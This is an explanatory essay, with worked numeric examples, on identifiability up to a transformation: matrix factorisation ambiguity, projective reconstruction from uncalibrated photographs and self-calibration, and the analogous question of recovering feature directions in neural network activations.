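# Projective ambiguity in multi-view reconstruction and the identifiability of feature directions in neural networks

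## What does it mean to recover something only up to a transformation?

In statistics, a model is identifiable if unlimited data would determine the values of its unknown quantities, which is impossible when two different sets of values predict exactly the same data. Many models fall in between, where the data determine the unknowns except for a specific family of changes. For example, a surveyor who measures only the distances between towns can draw a map of them but cannot tell which way is north. Rotating, reflecting or shifting the map leaves all the distances unchanged, so the surveyor has recovered it only "up to" these transformations.

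This situation arises in two fields that otherwise share little. Multi-view reconstruction, a branch of computer vision, computes the three-dimensional shape of a scene from several photographs. If the cameras' internal settings are unknown, the photographs determine the scene only up to a projective transformation, which keeps straight lines straight but can change lengths, angles and even which lines are parallel. In interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, researchers look for directions in a network's internal numbers that represent properties of the input, and they must ask how far the evidence determines those directions. The parallel between the two fields is debatable and does not hold in every respect.

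### One equation, many solutions

Suppose an instrument records two numbers at a time, and an analyst believes that every recording is a mixture of two underlying patterns. Let the columns of a matrix X be the recordings and the columns of D be the patterns, and let each column of A contain the amounts of the two patterns in the corresponding recording. The analyst then believes that X = DA, but knows only X.

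If the patterns are (2, 1) and (1, 3), a recording with amounts 1 and 3 is (5, 10), and one with amounts 2 and 1 is (5, 5). If we keep the first pattern but replace the second with (3, 4), amounts of −2 and 3 also give (5, 10), and amounts of 1 and 1 give (5, 5). We therefore can't choose between the two accounts from X alone.

The matrix M with columns (1, 0) and (1, 1) turns one account into the other, giving new patterns DM and new amounts M⁻¹A. Any invertible M would work, because M and its inverse cancel in the product, (DM)(M⁻¹A) = DA = X. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) shows that this holds for matrix factorisation in general, so the altered pair always fits the data as well as the original. In this small example, the converse is also true, and every exact factorisation of X comes from D and A through some invertible M. Because X is invertible,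 any other exact factorisation D′A′ must have an invertible D′, and setting M = D⁻¹D′ gives D′ = DM and A′ = M⁻¹A.

The ambiguity, or gauge freedom, of a problem is the set of changes to the solution that leave the data unchanged. Here these changes form a group, which means that any two made in succession are equivalent to a single change in the set, and each can be undone by another in the set. GL(2) is the group of all invertible 2×2 matrices, and GL(d) is the group of all invertible d×d matrices. A solution is identifiable up to a group when any two solutions that fit the data equally well differ only by a member of that group.

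An invariant is a quantity that keeps its value under every change in the ambiguity. The angle between the two patterns is 45 degrees in the first account and about 27 in the second, so it is not an invariant, and an analyst who reported 45 degrees as a discovery would be reporting an arbitrary choice. If a third recording equals the sum of the first two, its amounts are (3, 4) in the first account and (−1, 4) in the second, and in both they are the sum of the amounts for the other two recordings. That relation holds for every M. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) state the trade-off for neural networks in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*: the larger the group of changes one treats as harmless, the fewer quantities remain invariant.

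To shrink the ambiguity, the analyst has to add a constraint, some requirement on D or A that does not come from X. *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) accordingly defines a factorisation model as the equation together with the permitted sets for the two factors and a criterion to minimise, so that uniqueness belongs to the whole package. Forbidding negative numbers, for instance, rules out the second account above, with its amount of −2. It does not rule out everything. Adding t times the first pattern to the second, and adjusting the amounts to match, keeps every entry nonnegative for any t between −1/2 and 1/3. (What is left is no longer even a group, since two permitted steps in a row can lead outside the permitted range.)

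A tidier constraint requires the patterns to have unit length and be at right angles to each other. If D satisfies this constraint, DM does too only when MᵀM is the identity matrix, which means that M is a rotation or reflection, a member of the group O(2). We can hope to narrow the ambiguity to the order and scale of the patterns, in which case mathematicians call the factorisation essentially unique.

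### Cameras, layers and features

In the standard pinhole model of a camera, light from each scene point travels in a straight line through a single hole onto a flat image. Distant objects appear smaller because the projection divides by depth, which makes it nonlinear. Homogeneous coordinates make the projection linear by adding an extra number to each point. An image point (x, y) is represented by any triple (u, v, w) with u/w = x and v/w = y, so (4, 6, 2) and (2, 3, 1) represent the same point. A triple ending in zero represents a point at infinity. Scene points are represented by four numbers in the same way.

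In this notation, let X now be a single scene point and P the 3×4 camera matrix, so that the image point is x = PX, up to an overall scale factor. Hartley (2013), in *Projective Reconstruction*, derives the ambiguity in one line: PX = (PH⁻¹)(HX) for every invertible 4×4 matrix H. If every scene point X is replaced by HX and every camera P by PH⁻¹, all the images stay the same, because H⁻¹ and H cancel just as M⁻¹ and M did. A separate result, the projective reconstruction theorem, shows that no other solutions exist, given enough points in general position.

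A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of learned weights, then applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. The list that a layer produces for a given input is its activation, a point in a space of d dimensions, where d is often in the thousands. Each entry is the output of one neuron.

Much of interpretability rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that properties of the input correspond to directions in this space. An early sign came from language models of the 2010s, in which the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between those for "man" and "woman". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) expresses the hypothesis as a sum. The activation is approximately ρ₁w₁ + ρ₂w₂ + …, where each ρ measures how strongly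 the input has some property, or feature, and each w is that feature's direction. When many activations are the columns of a matrix, this is X = DA again, with feature directions in place of patterns.

The hypothesis holds for only some features. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists days of the week and months of the year among the exceptions, since some language models arrange them in a circle. It concludes that a claim of linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset.

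Superposition, in which a network stores more features than its layer has dimensions, is a further complication. The feature directions cannot all be perpendicular, so reading one feature picks up traces of others. Shi and colleagues give an example with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, with strength t, the readings along the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and discarding the negative readings recovers the feature exactly. If all three are active with equal strength, they sum to zero, and the activation is the same as if none were active. Superposition therefore adds an ambiguity that no invertible M describes, because even someone who knew all three directions could add the same amount to every coefficient without changing the activation. Ruling this out requires a further assumption, such as that few features are active at once.

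Superposition is easy to confuse with a rotation. Two features may lie along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Each neuron then responds to both features, although the features do not overlap.

### Four questions about a network

Someone who asks whether a network's features are identifiable may be asking any of four questions, and answering one does little to answer the others.

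One of them concerns only which internal coordinates are compatible with what the network computes from input to output. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, considers a layer whose activation h feeds into a linear map W. Replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹, for any invertible matrix D, leaves the output unchanged. When Cain did this to small trained image classifiers, their predictions stayed the same but the angles between activations changed. The argument is algebraic and does not involve the training procedure or the data. Which coordinates are compatible depends on the architecture and the place in the network.

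Suppose engineers train the same architecture twice on the same data, from different random starting weights. The algebra shows that the two representations may differ by an invertible map, just as every M gave a rival factorisation. Showing that they differ only by such a map requires either a proof of the converse or a measurement. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) describes a practical obstacle, which is that two independently trained networks have no common numbering of their neurons. A mismatch between neuron 17 in one and neuron 17 in the other may reflect a real difference in what the networks compute, or only a different ordering or rotation of the coordinates.

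The factorisation problem proper concerns a single network. The problem is whether the activations of one layer, recorded on a million inputs, split into features in only one way. Researchers attack it with tools such as sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions and rebuild each activation from a few of them. As Shi and colleagues point out, accurate reconstruction cannot by itself tell one set of directions from another, and being able to read off a feature's value is a weaker achievement than recovering its direction. The question of uniqueness makes sense even to someone who doubts that there is a true list of features. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that identifiability theory can address whether different methods arrive at equivalent features without assuming a true process behind the data.

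The remaining question is whether the features match the true factors that produced the data. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this in the usual way. An unknown map g turns the factors into an observation, and an encoder f turns the observation into a representation. The encoder identifies the factors up to a class of transformations if applying g and then f is equivalent to a transformation in that class.

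Their own example shows that "true factors" can be ambiguous. In a circuit with a resistor, one can measure temperature, resistance, current and voltage separately, but resistance depends on temperature and voltage is current times resistance, so only two of the four vary freely. A representation of all four and a representation of only temperature and current are both correct, at different levels of description, and neither shows which level an investigator needs.

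The choice of description has measurable effects. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear readouts of the network's activations classified pieces as black or white with 62 to 75 percent accuracy, but classified them as the current player's or the opponent's with 99 percent accuracy.

### Agreement and correctness

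Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, name the retraining question and the true-factors question. A model's representation is statistically identifiable up to a group of transformations if, for any two parameter settings that minimise the model's expected loss, some member of the group maps one setting's representation onto the other's. It is structurally identifiable up to the group if, for every such setting, some member of the group maps the representation onto the same latent quantity u, a part of the process that generated the data. Both definitions have a version with a tolerance ε for representations that match only approximately, and both assume unlimited data and perfect training.

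Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, at least in the exact case, because two representations that each match u must match each other. The reverse is not true, which Nelson and colleagues illustrate with ordinary linear regression on data that follow a curve. Let y be x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best-fitting straight line is y = x − 1/6, and every analyst with enough data will find it, even though the true relationship is a parabola. Similarly, if many training runs converged on one representation, that would not by itself show that the representation matches anything in the world.

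Nelson and colleagues work with three groups of transformations, each smaller than the last: invertible linear maps, rigid motions (rotations, reflections and shifts) and signed permutations, which only relabel coordinates and flip signs. Recovery up to a signed permutation is usually the best one can do, because nothing in a picture determines whether an object's horizontal position should be the first coordinate or the fifth, or whether it should increase to the left or to the right.

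### Where the two cases part

In multi-view reconstruction, only the photographs are observed, so the reconstruction must recover the space in which the scene's points lie as well as the points themselves. With an open model, whose weights anyone can download, a researcher can read the activations directly. A researcher who wants to split them into features already has the space, including the lengths of the activations and the angles between them, and lacks only the decomposition. Yao and colleagues stress this distinction. Mixing the feature directions by a matrix and the coefficients by its inverse leaves each activation unchanged, whereas a change of coordinates alters the activation itself. An activation therefore corresponds to the photograph when it has been recorded, and to the hidden scene when only the network's outputs are known.

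Yao and colleagues partly accept the objection that the freedom of coordinates is irrelevant to open models. Training returns one specific set of weights, and the geometry of those weights is a fact about that network. But if a property differs between two sets of weights that compute the same function, it belongs to the particular weights and the procedure that produced them. Anyone who attributes the property to something more general has to show that it is stable across random starting points and training runs.

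## Why do uncalibrated photographs fix a scene only up to a projective transformation?

Two different scenes can produce exactly the same pair of photographs, as a small example shows. Suppose one camera is at the origin, pointing along the z axis, and a second camera is one unit to its right, pointing the same way. Their matrices are P = [I | 0] and P′ = [I | (−1, 0, 0)ᵀ], where I is the 3×3 identity matrix and the bar separates it from the fourth column. A scene point at (1, 1, 2), or X = (1, 1, 2, 1)ᵀ in homogeneous coordinates, gives PX = (1, 1, 2) and P′X = (0, 1, 2). Dividing by the last entry shows that the point appears at (0.5, 0.5) in the first photograph and at (0, 0.5) in the second.

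Let H be the 4×4 identity matrix with its last row changed to (0, 0, 0.5, 1). Then HX = (1, 1, 2, 2), which is the point (0.5, 0.5, 1), half as far from the first camera as before. To compensate, we replace the cameras with PH⁻¹ and P′H⁻¹. The first camera matrix does not change. In the second, only the top row changes, from (1, 0, 0, −1) to (1, 0, 0.5, −1), and multiplying the new matrix by HX gives (1 + 1 − 2, 1, 2) = (0, 1, 2) again, so both photographs stay the same.

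The new cameras look plausible. The second has the same position, orientation and focal length as before, but its image centre has moved by half the focal length. Calibration matters because knowing the true image centre would rule out this reconstruction. The same H works for every other point, since H⁻¹ and H cancel for any X, and any other invertible 4×4 matrix would also work. Such a matrix has 16 entries, but multiplying them all by the same nonzero number makes no difference, so the family of alternative scenes has 15 degrees of freedom.

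The alternative reconstructions can look very odd. Suppose the scene contains a railway track running straight away from the first camera, with its rails along the lines (−1, −1, z) and (1, −1, z). H moves each point (x, y, z) to (x, y, z) divided by 1 + z/2. In the resulting 3D model, the rails converge toward (0, 0, 2), evenly spaced sleepers get closer together with distance, and the rails cross the sleepers at about 66 degrees instead of 90. The model has the perspective of a photograph built into its shape, but there is no reason to prefer the straight track based on the photographs alone.

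### Are there any other solutions?

The algebra does not rule out a quite different scene, not related to the true one by any H, that also fits the photographs.

A simpler kind of camera can leave more than a projective ambiguity. In *Inherent Two-Way Ambiguity in 2D Projective Reconstruction from Three Uncalibrated 1D Images*, Quan (1999) considered flat scenes recorded by three cameras with one-dimensional images, a fair model of some laser and ultrasound systems that work in a single plane. H and H⁻¹ cancel in the same way, with smaller matrices. But unless the three camera centres lie on one line, a second reconstruction also fits the images, however many points they contain. The map between the two reconstructions generally bends straight lines into curves, which a projective transformation cannot do. When Quan simulated a regular grid of points, the rows were straight in one reconstruction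 and curved in the other.

With ordinary photographs and enough points in general position, any two reconstructions that match the same images are related by a projective transformation. This is the projective reconstruction theorem. Faugeras proved it in *What Can Be Seen in Three Dimensions with an Uncalibrated Stereo Rig* (1992), and Hartley, Gupta and Chang proved it independently in *Stereo from Uncalibrated Cameras* (1992). Hartley recalls in *Invariants of Points Seen in Multiple Images* that the two proofs appeared within three weeks of each other at separate conferences.

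The proof depends on a 3×3 matrix F, the fundamental matrix, which links the two images of a point without involving the point itself. We choose coordinates in which the first camera is [I | 0], and write the second as [B | b], where B is a 3×3 matrix and b a column. The first photograph does not determine depth, so a first-image point x could have come from any scene point of the form (x, w). The second camera maps (x, w) to Bx + wb. As w varies, these positions trace out a line through Bx and b, called the epipolar line of x. The matching point x′ must lie on this line, so x′ · (b × Bx) = 0. Since b × Bx is linear in x, we can write it as Fx, and the condition becomes x′ᵀFx = 0.

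For the two cameras in the example, the rows of F are (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, −1, 0). The condition then requires only that a point appear at the same height in both photographs, as the image points (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0.5) do. The transformed cameras have the same F.

F is useful because one can compute it without knowing the cameras. For each matched pair of image points x and x′, x′ᵀFx = 0 is a linear equation in the nine unknown entries of F. Its coefficients are the nine products of one coordinate of x and one of x′, written x ⊗ x′. In Hartley's statement of the projective reconstruction theorem, if the coefficient lists from all the matched pairs have rank 8, meaning that exactly eight of the equations are independent, then any two reconstructions that fit the photographs differ only by an invertible H.

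In outline, the proof compares two reconstructions of the same photographs. Each has a fundamental matrix F that satisfies all the equations. Because eight independent equations in nine unknowns have only one nonzero solution, up to scale, both reconstructions must have the same F.

We can change coordinates in each reconstruction so that its first camera is [I | 0], and call the second cameras [B | b] and [C | c]. Since b × Bx is always perpendicular to b, bᵀF is zero, and so is cᵀF by the same argument. F has rank 2, so only one direction has this property, and c must be a multiple of b, say kb. After a suitable rescaling of the second matrix, b × Bx and b × Cx must also agree for every x. Each column of C therefore differs from the matching column of B by a multiple of b, which means C = B + baᵀ for some vector a. A 4×4 matrix that equals the identity except for a last row of (aᵀ, k) leaves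 [I | 0] unchanged and turns [B | b] into [B + baᵀ | kb], so it is the required H⁻¹. The opening example is the case a = (0, 0, −0.5), k = 1.

Once the cameras of two reconstructions match, their points match too, because each point lies where its two lines of sight cross. The exception is a point on the line through both camera centres, which could be anywhere on that line because its two lines of sight coincide. Bråtelund (2021), in *Critical configurations for two projective views, a new approach*, notes that adding cameras on the same line would not determine the point's position.

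*On the Existence of Epipolar Matrices* (2015) points out that the matrix solving eight of these equations may have rank 1, 2 or 3, whereas a fundamental matrix must have rank 2. Measurement errors usually make the rank 3, so the software has to replace the matrix with a nearby one of rank 2. Also, if image positions run to about 1,000 pixels, the nine products range from 1 to about a million, and small errors can ruin the answer. Hartley therefore shifts and rescales the coordinates in each photograph before solving, and he advises never skipping this step.

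### Counting points and photographs

We can estimate how much data a reconstruction needs by counting unknowns. A camera matrix has 12 entries and an arbitrary scale, which makes 11 unknowns, and each scene point has three. The choice of H accounts for 15 of the total, and each photograph of each point supplies two measurements. For m cameras (two or more) and n points, a finite set of solutions therefore requires

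2mn ≥ 11m + 3n − 15.

For two photographs this gives n ≥ 7, and for three it gives n ≥ 6. More photographs do not lower the minimum further, because five points always give fewer measurements than unknowns.

Seven points seen in two photographs do not always determine the fundamental matrix F uniquely. They leave a family of candidates F = λF₁ + μF₂, and requiring the determinant of F to be zero gives a cubic equation in the ratio of λ to μ. The equation has either one or three real solutions, so there may be three different reconstructions. An eighth point is normally enough to choose between them.

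Lines constrain the cameras less than points. Each photograph of a line confines it to a plane through the camera centre, and two such planes meet in a line whatever the cameras are, so two photographs of lines give no information about the cameras. With three photographs, nine lines are enough. *PLMP* (Kiehn, Ahlbäck and Kohn, 2025) lists all 291 combinations of points and lines, visible in every photograph, that typically leave a finite number of solutions with no more data than necessary. Of these, 73 have a single solution.

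Adding photographs does not remove the 15 degrees of freedom, because each photograph brings a new unknown camera that can absorb H. *Minimal Perspective Autocalibration* (2024) states that they remain for any number of views if the cameras' internal settings are unknown and may vary. Knowing that the settings stay the same would provide extra information. Triggs (1995), in *The Geometry of Projective Reconstruction I*, showed that the image coordinates contain a projective copy of the world, which is "all that can be inferred about the world from image measurements". He also found that the constraints on matching points come in only three basic types, linking two, three or four images, so a fifth image adds no new type.

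Extra photographs still improve accuracy. A point that appears in twenty of them has forty measured image coordinates for its three unknown coordinates, and the errors partly average out. To benefit from this, many programs fit all the photographs at once, solving for cameras P, points X and scale factors λ, known as projective depths, such that λx = PX for every measured position x. A genuine depth is never zero, but if the program allows λ = 0, x drops out of its equation.

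Nasihatkon (2014), in *Generalizations of the Projective Reconstruction Theorem*, extended the theorem to this setting and classified the false solutions. If the depths are arranged in a table with a row for each photograph and a column for each point, the table for every false solution has a row of zeros, a column of zeros, or zeros everywhere except in one row and one column. In some of Nasihatkon's experimental runs, the fitting converged to such false solutions. Constraints on λ that exclude all three patterns restore uniqueness up to H.

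### What the photographs do determine

If three points are collinear in one reconstruction, or a point lies on a certain plane, the same is true in all the others. But parallelism, angles and ratios of lengths can differ between reconstructions.

The cross-ratio of four points on a line is one number that a projective transformation preserves. For points A, B, C and D it is (AC × BD) / (BC × AD), where AC is the distance from A to C and so on. As an example, we can apply the same H as before to four points on the line (1, 1, z), at depths 1, 2, 3 and 6.

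| | A | B | C | D | AB : BC | Cross-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth in the original scene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 : 1 | 1.6 |
| Depth after applying H | 2/3 | 1 | 6/5 | 3/2 | 5 : 3 | 1.6 |
| Horizontal position in the first photograph | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 3 : 1 | 1.6 |

B is halfway between A and C in the original scene but not after H is applied, whereas the cross-ratio is 1.6 in both cases. Depths are enough to calculate it because distances along a line are proportional to differences in depth. H multiplies the gap between depths z₁ and z₂ by 4 / ((2 + z₁)(2 + z₂)), which is a factor of 2 / (2 + z) for each point. Each of the four points appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator of the cross-ratio, so these factors cancel. Photographing the points is also a projective operation, so one can measure the same cross-ratio directly from the picture.

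Equal numbers of unknowns and measurements do not guarantee that a problem is well posed. Kiehn and colleagues mention the case of eight collinear points in three photographs, which has 30 unknowns and 30 measurements but is still badly posed. The cross-ratios must be the same in all three photographs, so some measurements are redundant, and small errors make them inconsistent. Thomas (2023), in *The Geometry of Rank Drop in a Class of Face-Splitting Matrix Products*, works out when the equations for F are redundant in this way. The conditions involve cross-ratios and simple alignments for up to five matched pairs, and the classical theory of cubic surfaces for six.

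Points that are not collinear also have invariants if there are enough of them. Five points in general position have 15 coordinates but no invariants, because some H will map them to any other five such points. Faugeras could therefore use five points as a reference frame for the rest of the scene. Six points have 18 coordinates, and so three independent invariants, but one cannot compute these from a single photograph. Hartley and Mundy remark in *Invariant and Calibration-Free Methods in Scene Reconstruction and Object Recognition* that the only invariant one can compute from one image of unstructured points is the number of points.

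Projective invariants can be computed from two photographs with enough matches. Shashua (1992), in *Projective Structure from two Uncalibrated Images*, describes each scene point by a cross-ratio measured along its epipolar line, using two reference planes. These cross-ratios are enough to predict how the object will look from a third viewpoint, without computing any depths. Faugeras suggested that computer vision "may have been slightly overdoing it" in pursuing metric information, since a robot often needs only relative information. That view is reasonable for recognising an object or finding a route past it, but cutting a shelf to fit an alcove requires metric measurements.

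We also know that everything visible in a photograph was in front of the camera. Hartley and Mundy express this as a set of inequalities that rule out transformations such as an H that splits an object by sending a plane through its middle to infinity. The inequalities narrow the range of permitted transformations but still leave 15 degrees of freedom, much as forbidding negative numbers narrowed the factorisation problem without solving it.

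### Scenes with more than one reconstruction

The rank condition in the theorem can fail no matter how many points there are. A common case is when all the points lie on one plane, such as a flat wall. A single 3×3 matrix G then maps each point x in the first photograph to its match x′, so x′ = Gx up to scale. For any vector v, we can define F by Fx = v × Gx. This is perpendicular to Gx, so x′ᵀFx = 0 for every point on the wall. Since v has three free entries, the candidates for F span at least three dimensions, and the rank is at most 6. We can recover the pattern on the wall up to a projective transformation, but not where the cameras stood.

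Scenes on curved surfaces can also leave F ambiguous. If a second matrix F′ of rank 2 also satisfies x′ᵀF′x = 0 for every pair of matching points, then substituting x = PX and x′ = P′X gives XᵀP′ᵀF′PX = 0. This equation is quadratic in the coordinates of X and describes a quadric surface (the family that includes spheres, cones and hyperboloids) passing through both camera centres. A scene that lies entirely on this surface is consistent with both F and F′.

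As an example, we use the two cameras from the start of the section and let F′ have rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0). The surface is then yz = x(1 − x), a hyperboloid of one sheet, the shape of a cooling tower. The point (2, −1, 2) on this surface appears at (1, −0.5) in the first photograph and (0.5, −0.5) in the second. Now suppose we keep the first camera, give the second the rows (0, 0, 1, 0), (−1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), and replace each scene point (x, y, z) with (x, y, z, −xz/y) in homogeneous coordinates. The point moves to (0.5, −0.25, 0.5), but its images are still (1, −0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). The same is true of every point on the surface where y is not zero: its images don't change. No H maps one reconstruction to the other, because their fundamental matrices differ. The matrix F′ − F also fits the images, so this scene has three solutions, and adding more points from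 the surface will never reduce them to one.

These surfaces also explain why seven points are not enough. Seven scene points and two camera centres make nine points, and a quadric passes through any nine points. A rival reconstruction exists only if the scene points and both centres lie on a ruled quadric, which is one made up of straight lines, such as a hyperboloid of one sheet but not a sphere. *Projective Variety Recovery from Unknown Linear Projections* (2025) traces this condition to Krames, who published it in 1941.

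A third photograph removes most of these cases. Bråtelund (2024), in *A Classification of Critical Configurations for any Number of Projective Views*, found that with three or more cameras, the problematic scenes mostly lie on curves of degree at most four rather than on surfaces. Most of the cases that remain with three cameras can also remain with more, if the additional cameras are in the wrong places. Bråtelund also gives a counterexample to the main theorem for four or more views in Hartley and Kahl's earlier classification, and reports that his own previous list for three views missed at least one case.

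Real scenes with many points rarely meet these conditions exactly, because measurement noise alone is enough to break them. Scenes that come close are more of a concern, because reconstruction algorithms can become unstable near a critical configuration. Critical configurations are much more likely when there are only a few points.

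## What extra information removes the projective ambiguity?

Anyone who looks at the distorted railway model can tell that its converging rails are wrong, because real rails are parallel. This fact about railways, which does not come from the photographs, is enough to undo part of the distortion. Facts about the camera can also help, even when nobody knows anything about the scene.

The possible ambiguities form nested groups. *Overview of the different strata* (Pollefeys, 2000) lists four of them and the properties that become meaningful at each level.

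| Reconstruction correct up to | Degrees of freedom | New invariants | What a cube may look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| A projective transformation | 15 | Cross-ratios | A six-sided block whose edges converge |
| An affine transformation | 12 | Parallelism, ratios of lengths along one direction | A slanted box |
| A similarity | 7 | Angles, ratios of lengths in any direction | A cube of unknown size |
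| A Euclidean transformation | 6 | Actual lengths | A cube of the right size |

The third row is metric reconstruction. Going from projective to affine takes three numbers, which locate the plane at infinity and so determine which lines are parallel. Going from affine to similarity takes five more, which describe the absolute conic and so determine which lines are perpendicular.

### Parallel lines

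A point at infinity, whose last homogeneous coordinate is zero, represents a direction. All lines with the direction (0, 0, 1), such as the two rails, meet at (0, 0, 1, 0). The points at infinity form a plane. An affine transformation, which is an invertible linear map followed by a shift, can move points within this plane but not out of it, so parallel lines stay parallel. A general projective transformation can move the plane anywhere, including through the middle of the model.

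The railway model came from a matrix H that replaces (x, y, z, 1) with (x, y, z, 1 + z/2). This H sends (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 1, 0.5), which is the ordinary point (0, 0, 2), and it sends the whole plane at infinity to the plane z = 2. Someone who has only the model can find this plane from three sets of lines that are parallel in the real scene. In the model, the rails meet at (0, 0, 2). The sleepers are still parallel, and so are the vertical posts beside the track, so their meeting points are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), and z = 2 is the only plane that contains all three points.

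We can send that plane back to infinity with a 4×4 matrix that is the identity except for its last row, which contains the coefficients (0, 0, −0.5, 1) of the plane's equation, −z/2 + 1 = 0. In this example the matrix is H⁻¹, so applying it recovers the true scene. Usually the first three rows of the correction remain unknown, so the result is correct only up to an affine transformation. Pollefeys (2000) does the same with a cube in *From projective to affine*, using the cube's edges to find the three meeting points.

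Known length ratios also help. Suppose we know that three sleepers are evenly spaced, and in the model they lie at depths 2/3, 1 and 6/5. For evenly spaced points A, B and C and a point D infinitely far along the same line, the cross-ratio is simply AC / BC = 2. In the model, D must therefore be at the depth d for which

(8/15)(d − 1) / ((1/5)(d − 2/3)) = 2.

The only solution is d = 2, which is also where the rails meet. We can therefore find a point on the plane at infinity from a single row of sleepers, without using parallel lines.

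### Right angles

After parallelism is restored, a cube still appears in the model as a slanted box. Let A be the unknown 3×3 matrix that maps each true direction d to d′ = Ad in the model. The true dot product of two directions d and e is then d′ᵀSe′, where S = A⁻ᵀA⁻¹. Dot products determine angles and relative lengths, so anyone who knows S can calculate the true values of both from the slanted model without straightening it first.

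The matrix S describes the absolute conic, the set of directions satisfying d′ᵀSd′ = 0. In true coordinates this equation is x² + y² + z² = 0, which no real direction satisfies. Pollefeys (2000), in *Metric stratum*, describes the conic as an imaginary circle in the plane at infinity. In practice, it provides a way to measure angles.

For a flat floor, S is only 2×2, with rows (a, b) and (b, c). Suppose two edges of a square tile appear in the model as (1, 0) and (1, 2). The right angle between them requires a + 2b = 0, and their equal length requires a = a + 4b + 4c. Up to scale, the only solution is a = 2, b = −1, c = 1. We can now use S to correct other measurements. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) look perpendicular in the model, but their dot product under S is −1 and their squared lengths are 2 and 1. The true angle between them is therefore 135 degrees.

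In three dimensions, S has six distinct entries, or five unknowns if we ignore scale. Each right angle gives one linear equation, and so does each pair of equal lengths. A cube gives the five equations needed, three from the right angles between its edges and two from its equal edge lengths. *From projective or affine to metric* (Pollefeys, 2000) explains how to compute A from S by a standard matrix factorisation. The factorisation leaves a rotation undetermined, because replacing A with AR for any rotation R gives the same S. Apart from overall scale, this reduces the ambiguity from GL(3) to O(3), and it depends on a trustworthy way to measure angles.

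Surveyors can skip the intermediate steps if they measure the true positions of some points in the scene, known as ground control points. Hartley gives the minimum as five, with no four on one plane. Five points supply 15 coordinates, one for each degree of freedom in H. Because the measured positions are in metres, the reconstruction also has the right size and position.

### Self-calibration

Pollefeys (2000), in *Self-calibration*, divides the usable constraints into those on the scene, those on the camera's motion and those on its internal settings. Someone photographing an unfamiliar building with a hand-held camera, without measuring it or assuming that its corners are square, has only the constraints on the settings. Using these to reduce the ambiguity is called self-calibration, or auto-calibration.

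A camera has five such settings: its focal length f, the aspect ratio γ of its pixels, their skew s (zero if the pixels have square corners), and the two coordinates (u, v) of the image centre. The calibration matrix K has rows (f, fs, u), (0, fγ, v) and (0, 0, 1), and a camera at position t with orientation R has the matrix P = K[R | −Rt].

The absolute conic links K to the scene. It can be written as a 4×4 matrix Q*, the dual absolute quadric, which in true coordinates has 1, 1, 1 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its image is ω* = PQ*Pᵀ = KRRᵀKᵀ = KKᵀ, which depends only on the camera's settings and not on its position or orientation. Moving the camera does not change the image because the conic is infinitely far away, just as walking does not change the apparent positions of the stars. Turning the camera does not change it either, because the conic is the same in every direction.

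If H distorts the scene, Q* becomes HQ*Hᵀ, and H cancels as usual. In any projective reconstruction, each camera Pᵢ therefore satisfies

ω*ᵢ ~ PᵢQ*Pᵢᵀ,

where ~ means "equal up to scale". The reconstruction supplies the Pᵢ, and the task is to find Q*. A symmetric 4×4 matrix has ten distinct entries. Ignoring scale removes one, and a further condition, that the determinant be zero, leaves eight unknowns. They combine the three for the plane at infinity with the five for the absolute conic. In fact, the plane at infinity is the one vector that Q* sends to zero.

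For the railway model, Q* has rows (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0.5) and (0, 0, 0.5, 0.25). It sends the vector (0, 0, −0.5, 1), which again represents the plane z = 2, to zero. For both of the model's cameras it gives the identity matrix as ω*, which is correct. If we treated the distorted model as undistorted, we would use the Q* that is diagonal with entries 1, 1, 1 and 0. The first camera would still give the identity, but the second would give rows (1.25, 0, 0.5), (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 1), because its image centre would be shifted. Knowing that both photographs came from a camera with unchanged settings would be enough to reject this candidate.

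### How many photographs does self-calibration need?

A known setting gives one equation for every photograph. A setting that is constant but unknown gives one fewer, because the first photograph only establishes the value that the others must match. With m photographs, finding the eight unknowns therefore requires

m × (number of known settings) + (m − 1) × (number of constant but unknown settings) ≥ 8.

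| What we know about the settings | Photographs needed |
|---|---|
| All except the focal length, which may vary | 2 |
| All five are constant, none is known | 3 |
| Skew and aspect ratio known, the rest may vary | 4 |
| Only that the skew is zero | 8 |

If the camera's settings are constant but unknown, two photographs give only five equations, which leaves a three-parameter family of solutions. A third photograph brings the total to ten equations. Maybank and Faugeras discovered that one camera with constant settings is enough in principle to recover the shape of a scene up to a similarity. Hartley and Mundy call this a fundamental result, since a fully calibrated camera can do no better.

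Assuming constant camera settings simplifies the mathematics but is not always realistic. Kahl, Triggs and Åström (2004) point out in *Critical Motions for Auto-Calibration* that the focal length often changes between photographs, while the skew can usually be assumed to be zero. Even the last row of the table is therefore of practical interest.

Several solutions can remain even with the required number of constraints. For example, two fully calibrated cameras leave four candidate reconstructions. Longuet-Higgins chose among them by requiring the scene to be in front of both cameras.

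### Movements that reveal too little

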